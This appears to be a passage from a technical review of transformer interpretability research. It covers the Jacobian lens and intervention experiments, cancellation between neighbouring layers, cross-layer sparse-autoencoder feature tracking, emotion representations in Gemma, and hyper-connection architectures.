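A word that can be read from a hidden state may play no part in the computation, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the hidden states. They swapped a state's components along the J-lens vectors of two words and left the rest of the state unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After they swapped the components for "spider" and "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the question or the answer.

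On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. J-lens directions did substantially better than those of the other lenses in all three models. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the swaps worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both should take effect at the same depth.

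One test checked whether different operations read the same direction by swapping one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Results varied a lot by subject, and the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries but none of 48 for numbers.

These directions hold little of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states to get a vector for each concept, then split each vector into a combination of up to 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Salfati found a similar gap between variance and importance in experiments on GPT-2.

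The J-lens also finds some directions more easily than others. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that it favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow most, and in a consistent way, as they pass through the model. In open models, it identified these features better than standard baselines did. Because the lens can miss less coherent features, a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent it.

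### A test on GPT-2 that went the other way

In an independent test on GPT-2 with 60 new prompts, the J-lens gave the model's own top next token a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model (124 million parameters) and 22 of 23 layers of the medium one (355 million). The two were practically tied at the remaining layer, with median ranks of 220 and 221. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers and improved to about 5 to 38 in the last two.

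Too little data is probably not the explanation. The first J-lens used 30 sequences, and refitting it on 150 changed little, while 10 passages were enough for Sonnet 4.5. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published set of lenses for an open model, two lenses fitted on separate samples of 25 documents had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

The next-token result is consistent with that of Gurnee and colleagues, who found the same ordering in Sonnet 4.5. A lens that gives "spider" when the next token is "8" scores badly on this test but does what they designed it to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, similarly describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly estimating the next token, and the J-lens as measuring how a representation influences outputs.

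A second measure in the GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss because it covers the tokens one to five places further on. The J-lens counts effects on later tokens, so it might be expected to do better there. But at layer 9 of the small model, it gave those tokens several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did (a gap of 8 to 9 nats). In the medium model, the gap was about 5 nats one place ahead and 7 nats five places ahead. Even so, the words that come next in a text are mostly not the unspoken steps of a calculation, so a better test would use two-step questions that GPT-2 can answer. It would check whether the J-lens finds the intermediate word and whether swapping that word changes the answer.

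The fitted matrix also seems to have had a problem. Both lenses benefit from a shared constant that favours common tokens. With that constant removed, the J-lens's median rank for the right token at the first layer was 40,992 out of 50,257. A random ordering would give about 25,000, so noise alone is unlikely to be the cause. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the mean early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which suggests that a few extreme tokens had distorted the matrix. The logit lens still performed better after this change. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several tokens made no meaningful difference.

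Mistakes in computing a J-lens are easy to miss. The Olmo release describes four wrong attempts that all gave plausible readouts. One used the state entering a layer instead of the state leaving it, and the resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one. The GPT-2 test included a numerical check of the derivatives and a check that an identity matrix reproduces the logit lens, but neither would catch this kind of error. Comparing the result with a lens already available for GPT-2 would catch it.

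The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction has less room to improve the readout there than in other models. The test is a good reason not to expect the J-lens to improve every readout in every model, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-2's intermediate concepts have directions of their own.

### Results on other open models

The most detailed independent results come from *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), which studied the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it. The study asked questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and looked for the unnamed state at the city's token. On the 25 US questions that the model answered correctly, the state first appeared among the J-lens's top five words at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. No wrong state entered either lens's top five. For similar questions about countries,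 the medians were layers 15 and 24.

Layer 7 is in the first third of the network, where the J-lens gave only noise in Sonnet 4.5. Place names seem to be an easy case, since the J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1.

Zahedi and colleagues then swapped the state at the city's token, using four times the original strength. The model named the new state's capital in 92% of cases with J-lens directions and 38% with logit-lens directions. For countries, the figures were 98% and 25%. At the last token of the question, the state was just as readable in later layers, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of US cases, so a word could be readable without having much effect on the answer.

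The advantage can be much smaller. When Zahedi and colleagues looked for the model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, the J-lens found it only one or two layers earlier than the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, tested a single prompt, the spider question, on a related Gemma model. The J-lens was also earlier there, showing "Spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

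### Does adding updates make the stream linear?

John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the residual stream is linear only in a sense that isn't useful to researchers, although people often cite its linearity to justify lenses. The hidden state at a late layer is the sum of the updates before it. But if someone adds a vector $v$ at layer $q$, every later layer receives a different input and produces a different update, through normalisation, attention and the nonlinear part of the MLP. The final state is therefore not the old one plus $v$, or the old one plus any simple function of $v$.

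Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections has the same kind of linearity. Its state is also a weighted sum of all layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. If this sum made a lens valid, lenses would be equally valid for networks without residual connections. There is therefore no special reason to assume that the logit lens shows what the model will predict, and researchers should judge it by its results.

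There is a difference between the two kinds of network that this comparison leaves out. With residual connections, the final state after the intervention is

$$h'_L = h_L + v + \sum_{j\ge q}\big[f_j(h'_j) - f_j(h_j)\big]$$

The vector $v$ remains a separate term in the residual sum, in its original direction, whatever the later layers do. A network without residual connections has no such term, so $v$ is preserved only if each layer's weights carry it forward. Residual connections thus give every layer a default coordinate frame, though later updates can alter it.

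At layer 20 of 32 in Olmo, J-lens vectors from an untrained model had an average cosine of 0.51 with those from the trained model. Subtracting the identity from both lens matrices reduced the cosine to 0.008. If the remaining parts of the vectors are unrelated and equally long, the identity accounts for about half of each vector's squared length.

This reply explains why the logit lens can work, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the equation allows changes in later updates to cancel $v$ or swamp it. Hewitt allows that residual connections probably make additive functions easier to learn, which is close to the reply's point. His standard for judging lenses still applies, and by it the logit lens does well on GPT-2 and poorly on BLOOM, while J-lens directions are useful for only some intermediate concepts.

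### What a correction per layer measures

Each layer needs a different matrix, which looks like evidence that the coordinate frame rotates with depth. In Gemma, the cosine between a word's logit-lens and J-lens directions was 0.06 at layer 8 (87 degrees), 0.31 at layer 20 (72 degrees), 0.51 at layer 27 (59 degrees) and 0.79 at layer 33 (38 degrees). If every word's direction rotated like this, a direction found in one layer would soon be useless in another.

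But a low cosine can also occur when the original direction keeps its meaning. Suppose the later layers turn $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + 3x_2,\; x_2)$, and the first coordinate at the output is the score for "Texas". A vector along the first axis passes through unchanged, so that direction keeps its meaning. But the later layers also add three times the second coordinate, which might stand for "Dallas", to the "Texas" score. The J-lens includes this contribution, so its vector for "Texas" is $(1, 3)$, which has a cosine of 0.32 with the logit lens's $(1, 0)$. A rotation by 72 degrees would give nearly the same cosine, but it would change the meaning of the first axis.

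Adding a vector along the output direction can distinguish these cases. Zahedi and colleagues did this at the last token of a question, using a vector with the same norm as the hidden state. Adding the logit lens's direction for a chosen word made the model output that word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards. Such a large vector makes the test easier to pass, but the result suggests that the output frame is already usable a quarter of the way through the network.

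The J-lens direction reached the same rate only from layers 22 to 30. We wouldn't expect this from the two-coordinate example, where the J-lens direction raises the score fastest. The averaging probably accounts for the difference, because the J-lens includes effects on later tokens, while at the last token only the effect on the current position counts.

In Gemma, then, the residual stream can carry an output word from an early layer to later ones, but the model stores many of its intermediate results in other directions. The J-lens correction reflects what later layers will do with those results as well as any change of frame, so its size overstates how much the frame changes. Even so, a word's output direction is often the wrong place to look for the corresponding intermediate result in a middle layer.

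One correction per layer may also not be enough. Zahedi and colleagues found that J-lens swaps failed almost completely on antonym and translation questions, although copying the whole hidden state from another prompt succeeded in 80–88% of cases. The J-lens ranked words with many dictionary senses especially low. "Flat", for example, has 24 senses, and an average over contexts keeps only what they have in common. To address the same problem, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and calculates a separate average Jacobian for each.

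## Whether what one layer writes survives the next

A residual connection carries each layer's update forward, but a later layer can remove that update by writing its negative. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in many language models, the next layer partly cancels the previous layer's update on nearly every token. A tool that reads features from a single layer may therefore report features that are gone one layer later.

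### Neighbouring updates that oppose each other

Layer $l$ adds an update $u_l = f_l(h_l)$ to a token's vector. Patrawala and colleagues computed the cosine between $u_l$ and $u_m$ for every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens. For neighbouring layers, the averages were about −0.2, usually between −0.15 and −0.3, and as low as −0.4. They would be zero or positive if layers only added new information or strengthened what was already there. Updates from layers further apart mostly pointed in unrelated or similar directions. The pattern appeared in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, most clearly in the first two-thirds of each model. It was absent from GPT-2, which much interpretability research uses, and from Microsoft's Phi models.

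If two updates are equally long and their cosine is −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. Patrawala and colleagues used two null models to judge whether such cosines could arise by chance in Llama 3.1 8B. The first uses pairs of independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below the mean. Real updates, however, favour certain directions, and 500 to 800 principal components hold 80% of a layer's variance. The second null model allows for this by comparing a layer's update on one token with the next layer's update on a different token. Those cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean and −0.2 is about six.

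The second comparison is also evidence against the explanation that one layer adds a constant vector and the next subtracts it, because a constant would produce negative cosines between different tokens too. The opposition depends on what the previous layer wrote for that particular token.

This is compatible with the high CKA that Gahtan and colleagues measured between neighbouring layers' updates, since two sets of updates that are exact opposites have a CKA of 1.

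### How the stream can look stable

Suppose a token's vector has one large coordinate that holds everything written so far, and three small ones that stand for features A, B and C.

| | Earlier content | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before layer 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 10 writes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream after layer 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 11 writes | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
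| Stream after layer 11 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Layer 11 erases A, which made up half of the squared length of layer 10's update, even though the cosine between the stream before and after each layer is 0.99. The cosine between the two updates is only −0.24, because layer 11 also strengthens B and adds C. A mildly negative average cosine between updates can therefore hide the complete removal of some features. A researcher who looks only at the stream after layer 10 cannot tell that A will be erased and B will remain.

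### What makes the next layer respond

The opposition comes from training. Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent pattern 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's pretraining. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, negative cosines had appeared in the middle layers, and they then spread and strengthened. Two OLMo 2 models developed similarly. These measurements used a single text of about 500 tokens, though the results reportedly changed little with a longer one.

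Normalisation could in principle cause the cancellation. Layers read a rescaled copy of the stream that doesn't preserve its length, so they might write too much, and the next layer might then remove the excess. But Gemma 2 also normalises each layer's output, which should make lengths more predictable, and its cancellation is stronger than Gemma 1's. OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs and also shows cancellation.

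Patrawala and colleagues then counted, for each token, how many neighbouring pairs of layers had a cosine below −0.1. They chose this cutoff because the cosines form two groups, one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 such pairs and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had higher counts than ordinary English words. The count also rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation helps with tokens whose meaning depends on context.

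Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. "Jul" and "Today" averaged 14 and 13, but each occurred exactly 100 times, once per reply, with no variation. They presumably come from a fixed date line at the start of every conversation, where there is little earlier text to process. The token that opens a text had no cancellations in Llama, which Patrawala and colleagues attribute to its lack of context. But Gahtan and colleagues found that this token's vector is also extremely long in Llama, so normalisation would shrink any ordinary update to almost nothing before the next layer processed it.

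In their most direct test, they scaled the previous layer's update $u_l$ to $(1+\alpha)u_l$ in the next layer's input and measured the cosine between $u_l$ and the next layer's new update. As $\alpha$ rose from −1 to 1, the cosine fell almost linearly. Doubling the update ($\alpha = 1$) made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it ($\alpha = -1$) made the cosine positive, most strongly in early layers, which means the next layer partly wrote the missing vector itself.

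This is good evidence that the next layer responds to the update, and that the update and the response don't merely share a cause. It doesn't show that the response is specific to what the previous layer wrote. Showing that would require scaling an equally long vector that no layer had just written and finding a weaker response.

### Cancelled, reinforced or moved

To see which parts of an update the next layer opposes, Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian $J$ of that layer's update. If $\delta$ is a small change to the layer's input, the part of the response $J\delta$ that lies along $\delta$ depends only on the symmetric part of $J$:

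$$\delta\cdot J\delta = \delta\cdot\bar J\delta,\qquad \bar J = \tfrac12\,(J+J^\top)$$

The eigenvectors of $\bar J$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue gives the layer's response along one of them. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels the component along that direction, 0 means it leaves the component unchanged, and 0.5 means it increases the component by half.

They took 50 cases in which the next layer opposed the update and 50 in which it didn't, and in each examined the 50 eigenvectors that held the largest shares of the previous update. In the opposed cases, the eigenvalues clustered around −1, with a smaller group around 0.5. In the others, they clustered around 0. When the next layer opposes an update, it therefore cancels some directions completely and strengthens others, much as layer 11 did with A and B, rather than shrinking the update evenly. The chosen directions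 held only a little over 15% of the update, so the layer's effect on the rest is less clear.

Patrawala and colleagues find it odd that the very next layer erases what a layer writes, since this leaves only one layer to use it. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, which suggests a simpler explanation. Every layer may remove whatever is present along certain directions, regardless of which layer wrote it. The first layer after a write would then do nearly all of the removing, because little would be left for later layers.

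An eigenvalue of −1 also doesn't prove that information has gone. Take a layer that, together with its residual connection, rotates a plane by 90 degrees:

$$I+J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are −1, so the analysis would indicate complete cancellation, although the layer keeps every distance and only moves the content to new directions. This could plausibly happen in a real network, because Fernando and Guitchounts found that Llama's early layers map the directions they stretch most to almost unrelated ones. Training a probe for a feature before and after the next layer would show whether the layer had deleted the feature or moved it.

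Patrawala and colleagues interpret their results as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, having gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At the last token of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say they did not test this hypothesis. The intervention fits it only partly, because a layer that only rejected bad candidates would not supply a missing update. The next layer seems instead to keep the amount along a direction near some level, though a separate repair mechanism could also explain the extra writing.

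### Three consequences for interpretability

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites a representation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most entries of $a$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $a$ measures how active that feature is. Researchers or a language model then describe each feature based on the texts that activate it.

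These descriptions are often imprecise. Patrawala and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues in which a language model judged over half of the active features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. If a layer's output mixes lasting features with ones that the next layer cancels, an SAE trained on that layer would pick up both. If this explains the irrelevant features, the next layer should cancel them, but Patrawala and colleagues didn't check. Poor automatic descriptions would also produce the same judgements.

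The second link concerns steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the stream to change what the model does. According to the same work by Templeton and colleagues, this can take up to ten times the feature's highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues propose that the added vector has to overwhelm the next layer's cancellation. If that layer responds with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a push of strength $s$ leaves $(1+\lambda)s$, so leaving one unit in the stream takes

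$$s=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

An eigenvalue of −0.5 requires a multiplier of two, and the required multiplier doesn't reach ten until −0.9. At −1 no multiplier works unless the response levels off. The response does seem to level off, but only when the previous update is more than three times its normal size, according to the paper's appendix (the main text says twice). This experiment doesn't test the explanation directly, because it scaled a layer's whole update, whereas steering usually adds a single feature. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, which would be a useful experiment.

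The third link Patrawala and colleagues draw is to transcoders, which use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. They cite Paulo and colleagues, who found that transcoders had more interpretable features than SAEs. A transcoder is given the layer's input, so it could in principle learn a feature that means "remove A when A is present". A cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to several later ones, could represent both the proposal of A and its removal. Nobody has yet shown that this is why transcoder features are more interpretable, and Patrawala and colleagues trained neither kind of model.

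### Following a feature through the layers

SAEs trained separately on each layer produce unrelated lists of features, so tracking a feature across layers requires a rule for deciding when two entries are the same feature. The choice of rule affects how persistent features appear to be.

The strictest rule requires a feature to keep the same direction at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors from all layers of a model, mainly using the Pythia family. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Most features were active at many layers over a large sample of text, but on a single prompt most were active at only one layer, which varied from token to token.

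They measured this by treating a feature's activity as a distribution over layer numbers and computing its variance. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for a typical feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features together. On a single token, it was only about 1–10% of the feature's own total. These percentages compare variances, not the share of features that persist, but they can be converted into rough lifetimes. In a 12-layer model, a feature used equally at all layers has a variance of 11.9. Equal activity at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25, or 2% of that, and equal activity at four has 1.25, or about 10%. The results therefore correspond to average lifetimes of a few layers at most.

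Short lifetimes could mean that layers erase each other's work, but there are other explanations. The SAE keeps only the 32 most active features per token and layer, so a feature can drop out because others grew. A feature may also continue in a new direction, which the SAE would represent as a different feature. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by applying the tuned lens to each layer first. Features then lasted somewhat longer on single tokens, but the overall pattern did not change. Patrawala and colleagues also did not look for cancellation in the Pythia family.

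A looser rule counts two directions as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs. This is how a crosscoder works, as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. A crosscoder reads all layers at once, gives each feature a single activity $a$, and reconstructs every layer with that layer's own directions:

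$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}h_l+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_l=W^l_{\text{dec}}\,a+b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. Much of what the separate SAEs learn is therefore repeated across layers. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the separate SAEs.

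Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many stayed substantial across most of the model. Their directions were far more stable than chance but still drifted a lot, even at layers where the feature remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues also compared the input of an MLP with its output. Features present in both tended to have only weakly similar directions, so MLPs seem to pass on many features in a different direction. This supports the idea that some features that appear to be cancelled have instead moved to a new direction.

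Crosscoder features look longer-lived than those of Lawson and colleagues partly because a crosscoder feature has one activation per token for the whole model, so it can't be on at layer 5 and off at layer 6. If a feature appears briefly at different layers on different tokens, the crosscoder will tend to represent it as one broad, gradual feature.

A third approach matches the dictionaries of existing SAEs. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) looked for the one-to-one pairing of features at two layers of Gemma 2 that minimises the squared distance between their weights. They first rescaled each feature by the threshold it must pass to become active, because these thresholds grow with the norm of the residual stream. They then used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing.

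Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning between paired features faded gradually and stayed significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this partly to the SAEs, whose average number of active features fluctuates between 59 and 141 over the first few layers. They give no overall percentage of features that persist. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because one-to-one pairing matches even features that have no true counterpart.

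They also tried skipping a layer by computing its features, relabelling them as the next layer's, and reconstructing the next state. After layer 10 this did little harm. But reconstructing the old state with its own SAE and passing that on worked about as well, so the test mainly shows that the model can do without one layer.

The features that persist best across layers may be the least surprising. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the descriptions of matched features at neighbouring layers. The average similarity in meaning was 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with weakly similar directions. In Gemma-2-2B the gap was smaller (0.61 and 0.32). The strongest matches were overwhelmingly features for a single token, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt". The embedding already identifies the token, so the residual stream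 only has to carry that information forward.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports a matching method that finds substantially more matches with similar meanings than earlier methods, including between the first and last layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead trained each layer's features to predict the next layer's, and found closer correspondence than comparable methods in eight language models. Such features may be easier to study, but they persist partly because of the training objective, so they are weaker evidence of what would persist without it.

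### Removing what earlier layers already explain

If separate SAEs keep relearning the same carried-forward content, one remedy is to subtract that content first. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose several layers and fit a matrix $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict each chosen layer from the one before it. They then train the later SAE only on the remainder:

$$r_m = h_m-(A\,h_l+c)$$

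To reconstruct layer $m$, they apply the same map to the reconstruction of layer $l$ and add the SAE's output. They tested this on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and on layers of Gemma-2-9B spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart. Here $k$ is the number of active features allowed per layer.

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: variance explained, $k$ from 40 to 320 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.78–0.86 |
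| Pythia: accuracy of probes using five features, $k=40$ | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Pythia: removing a misleading attribute, $k=160$ | −0.013 | −0.124 |
| Gemma: accuracy of probes using one feature | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Gemma: targeted change to one concept | 0.220 | 0.252 |
| Gemma: rise in loss when all chosen layers are replaced in turn | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

Higher is better except in the last row. ReSAEs explain less variance but disturb Gemma's predictions about half as much. The disturbance is still large: a loss increase of 0.74 to 1.09 multiplies perplexity by two to three. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better on this test when few features were allowed, and ReSAEs overtook them at $k=160$. With $k$ of 80 or more, the damage from replacing several layers was also closer to the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone, which makes the combined effect of interventions easier to predict.

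Poduval and colleagues also fed every SAE clean states from the unmodified model, and ReSAEs again did better, raising Gemma's loss by only 0.03 to 0.06. This test provides little evidence about replacing several layers together, because each replacement overwrites the whole stream and so the last one erases the effects of the earlier ones. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because a ReSAE's reconstruction of the last layer draws on the active features of every chosen layer, while an ordinary SAE has only its own $k$.

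A ReSAE doesn't separate lasting features from those that the next layer will remove. A feature written at layer 7 and erased at layer 8 never appears in a dictionary for layers 6 and 12, but one written just before activations are read at layer 12 does, even if the next layer removes it. Because the method subtracts older content, such short-lived features could make up a larger share of what the SAE has to learn.

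### Emotion directions in Gemma

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found much more stability in Gemma-2-27B's representations of emotions, even though neighbouring updates oppose each other in this model family. The study repeated work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion and layer, Hollowell averaged Gemma's representations of the stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text.

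Hollowell used RSA on the cosines between these 171 vectors to compare every layer with layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Hollowell also correlated the main axes with human ratings of each emotion's valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated it is).

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Overlap of five nearest emotions | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation (size) |
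|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.882 | – | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Over the same layers, the average length of the stream's vectors grew more than fortyfold, from about 940 to 42,900. The arrangement of the emotions barely changed, which is possible because cosines don't depend on vector length.

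The early score of 0.89 is only slightly above the 0.88 obtained by averaging the embeddings of the words in the stories, without running any layer. The early layers therefore mostly keep an arrangement that comes from the vocabulary. Much of the detail also differs from layer 31, since the overlap between an emotion's five nearest neighbours in the early layers and at layer 31 is only 0.56. The network seems to build the arousal axis itself, and that axis becomes stable only from layer 27.

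Averaging helps explain how this stability can coexist with the cancellation between neighbouring layers. Each emotion vector is an average over most of the tokens in 1,200 stories, so a candidate feature that appears on one token and disappears a layer later would largely average out, leaving what many tokens share. The most stable layers are also mostly in the last two-fifths of the model, while cancellation is strongest in the first two-thirds.

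Even a similarity of 0.999 doesn't mean that an emotion keeps the same direction, because RSA on cosines can't detect a rotation. Some evidence suggests that the frame changes in earlier layers. When Hollowell read the vectors with the logit lens, the emotion's own word had a median rank of about 23,700 out of 256,000 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23. Testing whether a vector from layer 27 could steer the model at layer 34 would require comparing the two layers' vectors for the same emotion directly, or adding one in place of the other and checking for the same effect.

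## Replacing the single residual path

Most of the networks discussed so far carry each representation forward unchanged and add updates to it. Since 2024, several groups have trained models that carry it forward in other ways, such as in parallel copies or through learned weights. These models serve as experiments on what the plain residual path contributes. Many of them predict text better than ordinary transformers, but the successful ones still let earlier content reach later layers almost undistorted.

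### Several streams instead of one

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, gave every token several vectors, called streams, where an ordinary transformer has one. If $X_l$ is a table with one row per stream, a layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + w_l\, f_l(r_l^\top X_l)$$

The layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, $r_l^\top X_l$, and adds its output to each stream in the proportions $w_l$. The mixing matrix $A_l$ recombines the streams before the next layer. In the main version, the network adjusts all these weights for each token. The streams start as identical copies of the embedding, and the model sums them before its output step. Because each layer still processes a single vector of the usual width, the extra computation is small.

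At the start of training, $A_l$ is the identity and every write weight is 1, so the network behaves like an ordinary pre-norm transformer. In a 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 18.02 for the ordinary design, 17.95 with two streams, 17.51 with four and 17.45 with eight. A single stream with learned weights had a perplexity of 18.13, so reweighting one path brought no benefit. A larger model with four streams converged 1.8 times faster than the ordinary version.

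Zhu and colleagues also found that the inputs of neighbouring layers were much less similar with hyper-connections than with pre-norm, and they take this as a sign that each layer has more effect. But neighbouring layers can read different streams. If layer 10 reads only stream 1 and layer 11 reads only stream 2, their inputs may be unrelated even though the network carries both streams forward unchanged. So the lower similarity doesn't show that the stored representation changes faster.

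### How mixing can explode

In an ordinary residual network, the content of layer $l$ reaches a later layer $m$ with a weight of exactly 1. With hyper-connections, it arrives as

$$A_{m-1}\cdots A_{l+1}A_l\,X_l$$

Small deviations multiply from one mixing matrix to the next. A transformer block mixes its streams twice, once around attention and once around the MLP, so it takes only 42 blocks to apply 84 matrices. If every matrix amplifies a signal by 10%, the signal grows 3,000-fold by the end, and if every matrix shrinks it by 10%, about 0.014% is left.

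*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. The largest amplification that the product of matrices could cause peaked at about 3,000. The training loss jumped at around step 12,000, as the gradients became unstable.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of all streams stays the same. Such a matrix also can't lengthen any vector. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is itself doubly stochastic, so these properties hold across any number of layers.

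To obtain such a matrix, the model first computes an unconstrained one and exponentiates its entries to make them positive. It then applies the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), the first round gives (0.60, 0.40) and (0.33, 0.67). The rows now sum to 1, but the columns sum to 0.93 and 1.07. Further rounds approach (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63).

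Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, so the constraint holds only approximately. The largest amplification over the whole depth was about 1.6, and training stayed stable. These are the scores of their three 27-billion-parameter models, with four streams in the last two:

| Test | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
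| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

On average, hyper-connections add 3.6 points to the ordinary model's score, and the constraint adds another 0.9. So most of the accuracy gain comes from having several streams, and the constraint mainly keeps training stable. Some of the differences between the last two columns could be noise, since there is only one score per design. Training with mHC took 6.7% longer, even after the team wrote specialised code to limit the time spent moving four streams in and out of memory.

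### A stable signal can lose its geometry

The constraint limits how much a signal can grow, but it allows differences between streams to disappear. Suppose every layer mixes two streams with the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean of the two streams never changes, but each layer multiplies their difference by 0.8. After ten layers, the difference is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of its original size. Streams that started at 1 and 0 end at about 0.55 and 0.45. Every row and column of the ten-layer product still sums to 1, so the amplification that Xie and colleagues measure would be exactly 1.

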